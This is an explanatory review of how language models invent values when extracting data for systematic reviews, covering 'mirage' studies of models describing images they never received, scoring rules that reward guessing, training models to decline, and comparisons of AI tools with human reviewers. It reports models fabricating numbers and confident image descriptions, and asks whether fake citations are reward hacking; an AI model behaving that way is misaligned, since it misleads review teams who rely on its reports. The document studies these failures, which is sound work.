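Many extraction sheets impose a strict output format. The column for standard deviations accepts only numbers, and the prompt requires every field. If the paper doesn't report a standard deviation, no truthful entry fits the cell. A person would leave it blank or write a note in the margin, but a model instructed to return only numbers can do neither, and GPT-5.2's results suggest that it is likely to make up a number instead. The obvious remedy is to let the cell accept "not reported".

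Allowing a model to abstain does not always stop it from inventing an answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 language models on 200 made-up species names, asking them to assign each species to a "knowledge group". The prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown species. Of 11,399 replies, 66% correctly rejected the name, but 33.6% assigned it a group.

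The models differed widely. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano gave a false answer for 0.5% of the names, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, for 92%. The full-sized GPT-5 was right 97.5% of the time, slightly less often than gpt-5-nano, the smallest version. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that small models can find it easier to recognise their limits. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to work out how confident it is. That may explain gpt-5-nano's result, but the worst model was small too, so training probably matters more than size.

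The headings on a form can also act as hints. The survey *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* reports that models fine-tuned on randomised trials wrongly supplied details typical of a trial when given other kinds of study. A form with columns such as "number randomised" and "placebo group" could plausibly have a similar effect on a general-purpose model, especially if the search has returned a paper that isn't a trial.

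### Mirages

The missing-chart test counts replies but shows little about their content, which a group at Stanford University studied. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use the title word for a description of, or reasoning from, an image that the model never received. They distinguish a mirage, in which the input itself is imaginary, from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real input. The details in a mirage may be perfectly consistent with each other.

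The main experiment used Phantom-0, a new set of 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including X-rays, circuit diagrams and handwriting. The models received the questions with no images and no other instructions. GPT-5 judged the replies, and a reply counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. All the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The figures for single categories are rough because each had only ten questions, but an average that high leaves little doubt about the general behaviour.

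The replies were specific. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 identified kidney and cited its filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle and cited its branching fibres. Gemini 3 Pro said a crowd contained ninety-eight people. A reader could not distinguish these replies from descriptions of real images by the text alone, and "ninety-eight" looks more like a careful count than "about a hundred" would.

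Small changes to the prompt made mirages more common. Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", the kind of wording that testers use to improve accuracy when there is an image. Most models then produced mirages 90–100% of the time. The chat versions of the models detected missing images more often than the versions that other software uses, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt largely removed the difference. Extraction software often sends both kinds of text automatically, so if an upload fails, the model could receive a prompt that asks for visual evidence and mentions an attachment when there is none.

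Invented content can also be biased. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease more often, including heart attacks and melanoma. If models invent chart values in the same way, those values may be closer to published results, which favour striking findings, than to what is typical in the world. Nobody seems to have tested this for effect sizes, but it is a reason not to assume that invented values will be average and therefore harmless.

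### Right answers with no picture

Mirages are often correct, at least on benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the images. Without them, the models kept an average of 70–80% of their normal accuracy.

Those percentages include lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about X-rays and other scans, so random guessing would get about half of them right. But luck does not explain all of the correct answers. On MicroVQA, which asks multiple-choice questions with up to five options about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with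 and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and answer options must have contained many clues to the answers.

The team's strangest result was that GPT-5.1 answered questions without images less accurately when the prompt said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess than when the prompt was the same as usual. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried, even though the added text gave the model slightly more information. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better with the usual prompt in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

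Asadi and colleagues suggest that the two prompts put the model into different modes. When the prompt states that the image is missing, the model reasons cautiously from the text of the question. When the prompt is written as if there were an image, the model also draws on patterns from training, such as the kind of picture that usually accompanies a question worded this way. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores, which supports this explanation. But they compared the two modes in only one model, the extra sentences also changed the wording of the task, and they did not examine the model's internal workings, so the explanation is still a hypothesis, as they say themselves.

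Whatever the cause, a developer who chose between the two behaviours on accuracy alone would keep the mirage.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the behaviour inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. This time the models did receive the images. The researchers labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, when they removed the image. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the model's response without the image was that it couldn't answer. They then trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict the label from the model's activations. To stop the probes from relying on topic or vocabulary, they paired rewordings of the same question that had produced opposite labels.

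Probes on the main stream of activations reached up to 75% accuracy on these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Other probes used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and the best reached 97.4% on VQA-RAD. That result is less impressive because the labels also came from comparing answers with and without the image. A classifier that used only the words of the answers scored between 45% and 67%.

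The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, and Ben-Levi and colleagues think this is because mirages come in two kinds. In some cases the model can answer from the question's text alone and ignores the picture. In others the text doesn't settle the answer, and the model forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. To measure how much the text helps, they compared the model's log-probability for the correct answer given the question with its log-probability given only "What is the answer?". The question's text raised the log-probability by 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark, but lowered it by 0.41 on VQA-RAD.

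The evidence for two kinds of mirage is correlational, and the labels are imperfect. A model may give the same answer with and without a picture because the text suggests it and the picture confirms it. Still, the study raises the possibility that a model answers from expectation even when the right figure is attached. Rewriting questions so that they contain fewer hints about the answer should reduce the first kind of mirage, but would probably not affect the second.

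### What training leaves out

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train vision-language models. Training shows a model an image, a question and the right answer, and penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. Compare the best possible model with the best possible model that ignores images. The difference in their average penalty is:

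L(ignores images) − L(uses images) = I(A; V | Q)

The term on the right is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image V reveals about the answer A to someone who already knows the question Q. A model gains less from using the image when the question makes the answer more predictable. For yes-or-no questions that the image always settles, the average penalty for ignoring the image is 1 bit per question if both answers are equally likely. The penalty falls to 0.47 bits if the wording makes one answer 90% likely, and to 0.08 bits if it makes one answer 99% likely.

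That explains why a model might neglect an image it has. The reason is simpler for missing images, because the training data contain no questions that lack their image. No answer to such a question affects the training penalty, so training does not determine how the model responds. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model fills the gap with the image it would expect for that question. Pictures tend to enter the training data because they show something noteworthy, which would explain the excess of disease in the medical mirages.

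Their remedy adds the missing cases to training. The researchers first train the model to match questions with the right images, then show it each training question four times, with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. For the last three, the correct response is to decline. They applied this to ten open models, some several times with different random seeds, and tested each on 1,000 new questions. In cases where the models should have declined, they produced mirages 45.0–88.2% of the time before training and 2.9–18.1% afterwards.

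Mirages from blank images disappeared. Most of the remaining mirages came from wrong images of the right kind, and a reviewer should worry about these most. They are like uploading Figure 3 and asking about Figure 2 when both are bar charts with similar labels. People also find these cases hard to judge. Two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 blank images, so the remaining error rate is uncertain.

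The training also made models sometimes decline when the correct image was there. Across four training runs of a single model, the rate of these false abstentions varied from 3.5% to 25%. Each would appear in an extraction sheet as a missing value. This is usually less harmful than a fabricated value because a blank cell prompts someone to check, but a tool that misses a quarter of what it could read would save a review team much less work.

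### Scoring that rewards a guess

Neither of these explanations has much to do with how developers grade their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at OpenAI, think grading is a large part of the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they ask separately why models produce falsehoods in the first place and why later training does not get rid of them.

Their answer to the first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They imagine using the model to sort statements into valid ones and errors, by checking whether it gives each statement more than a certain probability. Half the statements are real and half are random errors. They prove that:

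error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate on the left is how often the model generates false statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements it could plausibly make, and δ measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. The last two terms are often small. A person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, for example, and pretraining tends to produce good calibration. So a model that can't tell true statements from false ones will generate false ones.

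A model can learn spelling from general patterns, but it can learn a birthday only if the date is in its training data. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from a simplified version of the problem. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The standard deviation in one arm of a trial is the same type of fact, since it may appear in only one table of one paper. If the page with that table is missing from the upload, the model is unlikely to remember the number and can at best produce a plausible one.

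The second part of the argument is that tests often reward guessing. Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 point, while an error and "I don't know" both score 0, then answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores nothing, so guessing never lowers the expected score, however small p is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to pick the version that guesses.

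They propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for an error, where t is a chosen confidence level. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 preprint), and 9 points for 90%.

Two OpenAI models show how much the rule matters. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1%. The scores in the lower half of the table follow from those in the upper half.

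| Per 100 SimpleQA questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a 1-point penalty (t = 50%) | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a 3-point penalty (t = 75%) | −56 | −201 |

With no penalty, o4-mini wins by two points. It attempted 51 more questions and got two more right and 49 more wrong. A penalty of just over 0.04 points per error would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of one point, both models score below zero, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would score higher than either. These penalized scores aren't quite fair, because the questions didn't mention a penalty, and the models might have abstained more if they had.

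In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues therefore put more weight on stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. When they stated the rule, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, which suggests that it had been declining to answer some questions it could get right.

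They also show that judging models by accuracy alone can discourage developers from making them more cautious. They tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy. A developer who reports only accuracy would see it as a step backwards.

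Data extraction tools should have a high confidence threshold for giving a value. If a tool abstains, a reviewer spends a few minutes checking the paper, but an invented value may never be noticed. Yet a tool that earns one point per correct cell and nothing for anything else has a threshold of zero, so it gives a value however unsure it is.

### How much do incentives explain?

The most sweeping objection is that invention is built into the technology. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that a transformer, the design behind most current language models, can only continue a text. In their view, it has no internal representation of the gaps in its information, so it cannot choose between guessing and abstaining, and "I don't know" is another learned pattern. Better scoring may change how often models guess, they argue, but it cannot remove the cause, so an external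 check is necessary. They report that a system that compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks what it cannot confirm prevented all false answers in their experiments.

Training alone probably won't eliminate invented values, and readings are well suited to an external check because the source document is available. The claim that models have no usable signal of their own ignorance is harder to accept. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Even if "I don't know" is only a learned pattern, the sharp fall in mirages after training shows that models can learn to produce it in roughly the right places, which is most of what matters to someone filling in an extraction sheet.

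The same paper describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI replies that models can still avoid inventing answers by abstaining when they are uncertain. Training on human ratings is another possible cause, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. A user who asks for the height of the third bar has assumed that there is one, so an answer of 32 is more agreeable to them than a correction.

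The experiments on missing images pose a narrower problem for the incentive account. Ahmed and colleagues found that generic refusal training did not produce the improvement; the model had to see the blank and mismatched images themselves. If models supplied values simply because abstaining goes unrewarded, rewarding them for declining in general should have helped. The finding fits the uneven results for gpt-5-thinking, which improved dramatically on missing charts but only modestly on other kinds of unanswerable questions. Rewards for abstaining seem to work mainly in the situations that the training covers, so an extraction tool may need training on missing pages, cropped tables and wrong supplements, as well as a better scoring rule.

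It is also difficult to tell whether a model invents a reference because training rewards an answer or because it cannot retrieve the real one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both as contributing causes but do not test them separately. The study is designed to compare requests about obscure but real items with requests that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to help with either, but the honest response differs.

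The missing-chart test partly avoids this difficulty. A deleted chart can't be read, so the only relevant ability is noticing that it is missing. GPT-5.2 was presumably equally able to notice this whether or not the prompt demanded an integer, yet it attempted an answer 88.8% of the time under the strict format and 54% under the lenient one. If the two sets of questions were otherwise similar, which OpenAI does not specify, the instruction caused the 35-point gap. The attempts under the lenient format could be due to inability, incentive or both.

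## How accurately AI tools extract data for reviews and meta-analyses

Tests with deleted charts show that models can invent values, but a review team needs to know how many cells in its extraction sheet will be wrong. Review teams take most of their data from text and tables rather than charts. Clark and colleagues found five peer-reviewed studies of extraction accuracy up to January 2025, with error rates from 4% to 31% and a median of 14%. The rates vary partly because the tools and tasks differ and partly because researchers count errors differently.

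### One sheet, several scores

Suppose a sheet has 20 cells for one paper. The paper reports 16 of the values and lacks the other four. An AI tool enters 10 of the 16 correctly, misreads one and omits five. Of the four values the paper lacks, the tool correctly marks three as "not reported" and invents one. The figures that follow all describe this sheet.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
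| Precision | 10 correct values out of 12 that the tool gave | 83% |
| Recall | 10 correct values out of 16 in the paper | 63% |
| Per-field accuracy | 13 correct cells out of 20 | 65% |
| Invented values, as a share of all cells | 1 out of 20 | 5% |
| Invented values, as a share of values given | 1 out of 12 | 8% |
| Invented values, where the paper has no value | 1 out of 4 | 25% |

Many studies also report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). Here it is 71%.

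A vendor could honestly advertise the 83% while a critic quoted the 63%. Per-field accuracy is the easiest figure to inflate because it counts correct blanks as successes. If the team added 20 columns for items the paper doesn't report, and the tool left them blank, accuracy would rise from 65% to 83% while precision and recall stayed the same. The rate of invented values depends even more on the denominator, and the 25% matters most to a reviewer whose papers have many gaps.

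Researchers also differ over how to count misread values. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) counts each one twice, as a false positive because the tool's value is wrong and as a false negative because the right value is still missing. Gulikers's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating LLM-Based Extraction of Meta-Analytic Data from Scientific Papers* (2026), usually counts it only as a false positive, which removes the misread cell from the recall calculation. Recall in the example then becomes 10 out of 15, or 67%.

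Some studies measure how much a model's extraction overlaps with a human's, rather than scoring each item as right or wrong. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) compares models with a human extraction of 536 papers that took about a year. Its measures include the Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient. The Jaccard index is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of distinct items on either. The overlap coefficient normally divides the number of shared items by the length of the shorter list. If a person lists four items and the model lists two of them, the Jaccard index is 0.5, but the overlap coefficient is 1, the highest possible score.

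A team can also measure accuracy by paper instead of by cell. If each paper has 20 cells and a tool gets 97% of cells right, with errors falling at random, it will get every cell right in only 54% of papers. Real errors cluster in difficult papers, so the true share should be higher, but published results still show lower accuracy for whole papers than for single cells. *Accuracy of LLMs to retrieve numeric data for meta-analysis in dentistry* (Caponio and Adamo, 2026) tested four models and found very high accuracy on single numbers, with only three hallucinations, all from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Errors increased when whole outcomes and whole studies were scored, and omissions were the main limitation when the models worked through full papers. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (2026), a case study from health economics, reported average accuracy of 72.9%,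 with no paper extracted entirely correctly.

### From missing values to misplaced ones

In an early test, *Evaluation of the Use of ChatGPT in Data Extraction*, Martin, Roussi and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4.0 the same prompt and the same four documents three times a day for a week, then once a day for four weeks, starting around the end of 2024. It returned incorrect data in 17.5% of instances, missed data in 9.7% and fabricated data in 1.2%. Its answers changed from run to run, and it got the number of participants right in 62% to 100% of runs, depending on the document. Four documents are too few to establish a general error rate, and the model is now obsolete, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

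*What level of automation is "good enough"?* covers more papers, but it also tested old models. The researchers took 58 trials from six published meta-analyses on hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. Two trained staff built the reference standard from the trial papers, with help from medical experts. The table shows precision and recall for statistical results, such as averages, standard deviations and sample sizes.

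| Model | General prompt | Customised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% precision, 21% recall | 81% precision, 38% recall |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% precision, 45% recall | 95% precision, 76% recall |
| Grok-3 | 94% precision, 39% recall | 92% precision, 70% recall |

With a general prompt, the models were usually right when they gave a value but missed more than half of what the reviewers wanted. Customised prompts raised recall by an average of 14.8 percentage points across all types of data and lowered precision by less than one. Merging the three models' answers raised recall by 5.9 points, and asking each model to review its own work raised it by only 1.8. Missing fields made up 87.8% of all errors.

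The size of the first gain suggests that many omissions came from incomplete instructions. The reference standard contained only the outcomes that each meta-analysis had used, and the general prompt didn't list them. A request for "outcome data", for example, doesn't specify bone density at the hip and spine. Recall rose sharply when the customised prompts listed such outcomes, but the best model still missed about a quarter of the statistical results.

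The study can't show how often the models invented values. Its scoring scheme labelled every error other than a missing field "hallucinated" and divided these errors into wrong values, wrong units and vague answers. A number copied from the wrong trial arm and a number with no source would both count as wrong values.

Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, looked more closely at values that end up in the wrong place. They gave GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, a large open model, 52 papers from five fields and asked for progressively more complete records. A simple request was for the sample size alone. The hardest was for every association a paper reported, with its independent variable (the supposed cause or predictor), dependent variable (the outcome), statistical method, conditions and effect size. An answer counted only if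 every part was right. The scores below are averages over both models, and over runs with one paper at a time and with all of a field's papers together.

| What the model had to return | F1 |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| List of variables | 0.44 |
| Pairs of independent and dependent variables | 0.26 |
| Pairs with their statistical method | 0.21 |
| Pairs with method, conditions and effect size | 0.00 |

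The models often found the right information but combined it incorrectly. They swapped the independent and dependent variables in 15.5% of their incorrect answers to questions about variable pairs. When given one paper at a time, they matched a real pair to the wrong method, effect size or condition in 21.6% of their incorrect answers to the two hardest questions. This happened most often with papers that analysed the same variables several times.

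The score of zero probably understates how well the models would do in ordinary review work, where a team usually wants a few specified results from each paper. Some of these papers contained more than 50 associations. The analysis also shows signs of a problem. Tan and D'Souza report an average recall of 0.45 on the hardest question for papers with one to five associations, which is incompatible with an F1 of zero unless they scored the two analyses differently. They also give the combined length of each field's papers as about 20,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 per paper. That is very short for a full article, so either the figure is wrong or the models lacked much of the text. The drop from simple to complex requests is more convincing than any single score.

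Gulikers's Delft thesis tests models on a task closer to real data extraction, using 56 papers from a meta-analysis on learning with social robots. For each of 193 combinations of group, outcome and time point, the models had to return the number of participants and the averages and standard deviations before and after the lesson, which made 965 values in total. Gulikers checked the values from the original meta-analysis against the papers and used the checked values as the reference standard. A reading counted as correct if it was within 1% of the reference value for text and tables, or within 4% for figures.

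The highest F1 was 0.81, for Claude Opus 4.6 when it received each paper as structured text instead of a PDF. The lowest was 0.70, for GPT-5.2 with PDFs. The other models were two versions of Gemini 3.1. Figures were the hardest to extract data from, despite the wider tolerance. The best score for any combination of model and format was 0.90 on papers with their results in text, 0.84 on tables and 0.71 on figures.

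Unlike the older models, these newer ones were weaker on precision (61–76%) than on recall (81–89%), mainly because they returned extra rows. When a row matched nothing in the reference standard, every number in it counted as a false positive, even if the model had copied it perfectly from the paper. Many of these "errors" may therefore be true readings that the meta-analysis didn't need. Gulikers also thinks the prompt encouraged the models to list every plausible row.

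To test reading separately from row selection, Gulikers took 17 papers on which the models had repeatedly returned the wrong rows and told the models exactly which rows to fill in. F1 rose from 0.40–0.48 to 0.77–0.89. Part of that rise was inevitable, because the second task was easier and Gulikers had chosen the papers for their poor scores. But a gain this large suggests the models could read most of the numbers when told which ones the team wanted.

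Gulikers checked the low-scoring papers by hand and found real extraction failures in 18, 15 of which presented their results in figures. The most common problem was missing standard deviations, often because the model had to interpret error bars, which most chart benchmarks leave out.

A small demonstration suggests that how a team uses a model can matter as much as which model it uses. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro tried once to extract a table of subgroup results from a cancer trial. It made at least one error in eight of the 12 rows and omitted two. A multi-agent system using the same model got the whole table right. In that system, an agent proposed values and then reread the PDF to correct them. The system's developers chose the example, so it doesn't show how often rereading works.

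Newer models omit less data than those of early 2025, and they read text and tables fairly well when told which row to fill. They still choose the wrong rows and read error bars poorly. Developers have since released stronger models, so current error rates may be lower.

### Elicit on seven reviews

Many review teams use a commercial product built on these models, such as Elicit, which lets users upload papers and define a column for each item they want. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues tested Elicit on seven of their own reviews in the environmental and life sciences (*Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*). For each review, they wrote prompts using eight papers and then tried them on eight new ones. They compared the results with the published data, which two people had extracted independently or one had extracted and another had checked.

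A variable was dropped if Elicit couldn't extract it correctly from at least seven of the eight development papers within five rounds of rewriting. Of 90 variables, 70 passed. On new papers, only 48 of those 70 reached the same standard. Average accuracy on the new papers was 86.6%, but this leaves out the 20 variables that Elicit had failed.

Much of the drop was predictable. If Elicit extracts a variable correctly from 80% of papers, it has an even chance of getting at least seven of eight right on the first attempt, and rewriting the prompt for the same eight papers raises that chance. A score on development papers partly measures luck. Knowing the size of the drop helps readers interpret studies that report no separate test.

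Lagisz and colleagues repeated the test in June 2025, after Elicit had changed its algorithm to a "high accuracy" mode, and found an accuracy of 82.1%. The difference from the earlier result could be due to chance (p = 0.053), but the new mode evidently brought no large improvement.

Lagisz and colleagues also didn't test Elicit on the numbers a meta-analysis needs most, the values for calculating effect sizes, because papers often report these in figures and tables, which their version of Elicit couldn't read. About half of the variables they tried were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a paper had a conflict of interest statement.

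Elicit performed similarly in other tests on descriptive data. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, compared it with a human reviewer on 20 trials. Only 4.3% of its answers clearly deviated from the reviewer's, but 45.7% matched in part, and 29.3% contained more than the reviewer had recorded. How well Elicit did depends largely on how one counts the partial matches. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* reports precision, recall and F1 scores of 88.8–92.2% for Elicit and ChatGPT, with confabulations in about 4% of the data.

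Elicit advertises 96% accuracy for data on methods, participants and interventions, a list that does not include outcomes. The company also cites a preprint of a randomised trial in which its tool had a hallucination rate of 1.0%. As the example sheet shows, such a rate is of little use without its denominator.

### AI tools and human reviewers

People also make many mistakes when extracting data, so an AI tool can improve a review without being perfect. The fairest test is to give people and the tool the same papers and score both against the same standard.

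*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-assisted and human-only data extraction in six reviews that were already under way. In the AI-assisted arm, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. The adjudicators didn't know which arm the results came from. Across 9,341 items from 63 studies, the AI-assisted arm was 91.0% accurate and the human-only arm 89.0%, or about 840 errors against 1,030. Recall was 89.4% against 86.5%, and precision was about 99% in both. The AI-assisted arm also saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

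This is strong evidence in favour of AI assistance. It comes from working reviews, the judges were blinded, and the Claude versions used (2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet) are far weaker than current ones. But the assistance mostly reduced minor errors. Major errors affected 2.5% of items in the AI-assisted arm and 2.7% in the human arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because a person checked everything Claude produced, the study didn't measure how accurate the data would be without the check.

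The case for going further rests largely on otto-SR, an automated system that Cao (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, presents as outperforming the traditional workflow of two human reviewers. On 4,495 data points from 495 studies, it was 93.1% accurate, against 79.7% for the human researchers. According to the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki, its extraction model was o3-mini, a small model since overtaken by newer ones. The system also reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which the preprint equates to about 12 years of human labour. If a small model from early 2025 can make a third as many errors as trained people, it is reasonable to expect a current one to do better.

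Whether otto-SR is more accurate than people depends on who the people are. Those it was compared with made errors in 20.3% of items, almost twice the rate in Gartlehner and colleagues' human arm. A later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes them as "graduate-level human researchers". The table shows the three direct comparisons.

| Comparison | Items | AI error rate | Human error rate |
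|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues: Claude with human verification | 9,341 | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Cao: otto-SR | 4,495 | 6.9% | 20.3% |
| Lagisz and colleagues: Elicit | 208 | 10.6% | 1.9% |

The AI error rates are all within four percentage points of each other, while the human rates differ by a factor of ten. The human rate of 1.9% is low for two reasons. Many of the 208 items were simple facts about reporting, such as whether the authors had shared their data. The rate also counts only disagreements between the two people who produced the reference standard, so it misses errors they both made.

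Neither extreme is a good guide to human performance in general. The older studies that Tahmasebi and colleagues cite found that people made errors in about 15% of extracted items, close to the median of 14% for AI tools in Clark and colleagues' review. These averages cover different tasks and different definitions of an error, but they suggest that human extraction is not nearly perfect and that AI extraction is not unusually bad.

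Gartlehner and colleagues reported that 9% of items were wrong in one arm and 11% in the other, which means at least 80% were right in both. Yet the two arms agreed on only 77.2% of items. Some of the disagreements were therefore probably between two acceptable answers that differed, for example, in wording or level of detail. A team that counts every disagreement between a person and an AI tool as an error will overestimate how often one of them is wrong.

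There is little randomised evidence on data extraction. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a pilot study that compared experts working alone with experts using an AI tool called LEADS, on both screening and data extraction. In the screening part, 15 clinicians worked with or without the tool on randomly assigned topics. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, two participants each extracted data from five studies by hand and corrected an AI tool's extraction for another five. The results favoured the AI tool, but two participants are too few to tell much about how reviewers in general would perform.

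### When the reference standard is wrong

All of these scores depend on a reference standard that people made, and people make mistakes. Let e be the tool's true error rate and r the share of items that are wrong in the reference standard. Let s be the share on which both have the same wrong answer. If the tool is no more or less likely to be right where the reference is wrong, then:

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × (1 − r) + s

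If a fraction r of the reference values is wrong, a perfect tool can score no higher than 1 − r. When r is 15%, the perfect tool will appear to make errors in 15% of cells. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time will score about 81%, assuming it never repeats the reference's mistakes. If 1.5% of the reference values are wrong, the same tool will score about 94%.

Shared mistakes instead inflate the tool's score. If a confusing table leads both the reviewer and the tool to record a standard error as a standard deviation, the two values agree and the tool's wrong value is counted as correct. These are called correlated errors because both extractors tend to make them on the same items. They may be common, since a badly labelled table can mislead anyone.

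Both kinds of problem occur in practice. Gulikers corrected 14 of the 965 cells in the original meta-analysis, or 1.45%. Lagisz and colleagues found eight errors in their own published data, less than 1% of the total, by checking where Elicit disagreed. A single reference error can affect several scores. If the original reviewers put a result in the wrong row, a model that fills the row correctly may be marked wrong on all five cells.

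Correcting the reference standard improves it but can bias the results in the tool's favour. Lagisz and colleagues looked for errors where the tool and the reference disagreed. After running the models, Gulikers looked for errors where several models gave the same answer and it differed from the reference. If a reference standard has 15 errors, and the tool gives the right value for ten and repeats the other five, checking the disagreements will find the ten and raise the tool's score, but the five shared errors will still count as successes. To find shared errors, someone has to check a sample of the agreements too. Gulikers reduced this problem by checking all the papers before running the models.

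Some questions have no single right answer to put in the reference standard. *OpenExtract* (2026) compares three models with two researchers on 150 data points from ten papers. The researchers agreed with each other much more than with the models, partly because they had discussed how to interpret the questions and the prompts couldn't capture all of it. The evaluation therefore accepts any answer that either researcher gave, and counts a value as missed only if both researchers had found it. This is reasonable for questions of interpretation, but if one researcher misread a standard deviation printed in a table, a model that gave the same wrong value would be marked correct.

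### How well researchers test these tools

In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (June 2026), Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies of language models on review tasks, including data extraction and screening. The studies, which contained 440 separate tests, scored an average of 0.52 out of 1 for transparent reporting, 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol.

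Researchers should choose the papers for the final test before they start improving their prompts, because otherwise the score may be too high. The most worrying result is that they didn't report doing this in 99.8% of the tests (all but one), though some may have done it without mentioning it. In Lagisz and colleagues' study, all 70 chosen variables met the standard on the development papers, but 31% of them failed it on new ones.

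Clark and colleagues found related problems in their smaller set of studies. Researchers often already knew the answers to the tasks they set, or changed the prompts during the evaluation to improve the results. A model tested on published reviews may also have seen the finished data during training, in which case a good score would partly reflect memory.

Recent studies still have such weaknesses, though some disclose them. *EviStreams* (2026) describes an extraction tool tested on 125 studies from four reviews. The developers refined its instructions on pilot papers from the same reviews, so they don't know how well it would do on a new review without that preparation. They also didn't measure how closely the people who made the reference data agreed with each other, and the model that graded free-text answers came from the same company as one of the models it was grading. Tan and D'Souza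 relied on a single annotator and considered an agreement check unnecessary because the task was factual. Gulikers's 14 corrections in a dataset of plain numbers are good evidence that factual tasks need this check too.

Lai and colleagues found that two thirds of the 837 claims they collected were weakly worded. Authors claimed better performance than a comparator in 64.8% of the tests and readiness for practical use in 47.5%, almost always with qualifications. Missing details are a bigger problem than hype, because readers can't check even a modest claim without the prompts, model version and test set. Christian Cao, who led the otto-SR study, co-wrote the survey, so the criticism doesn't come only from sceptics.

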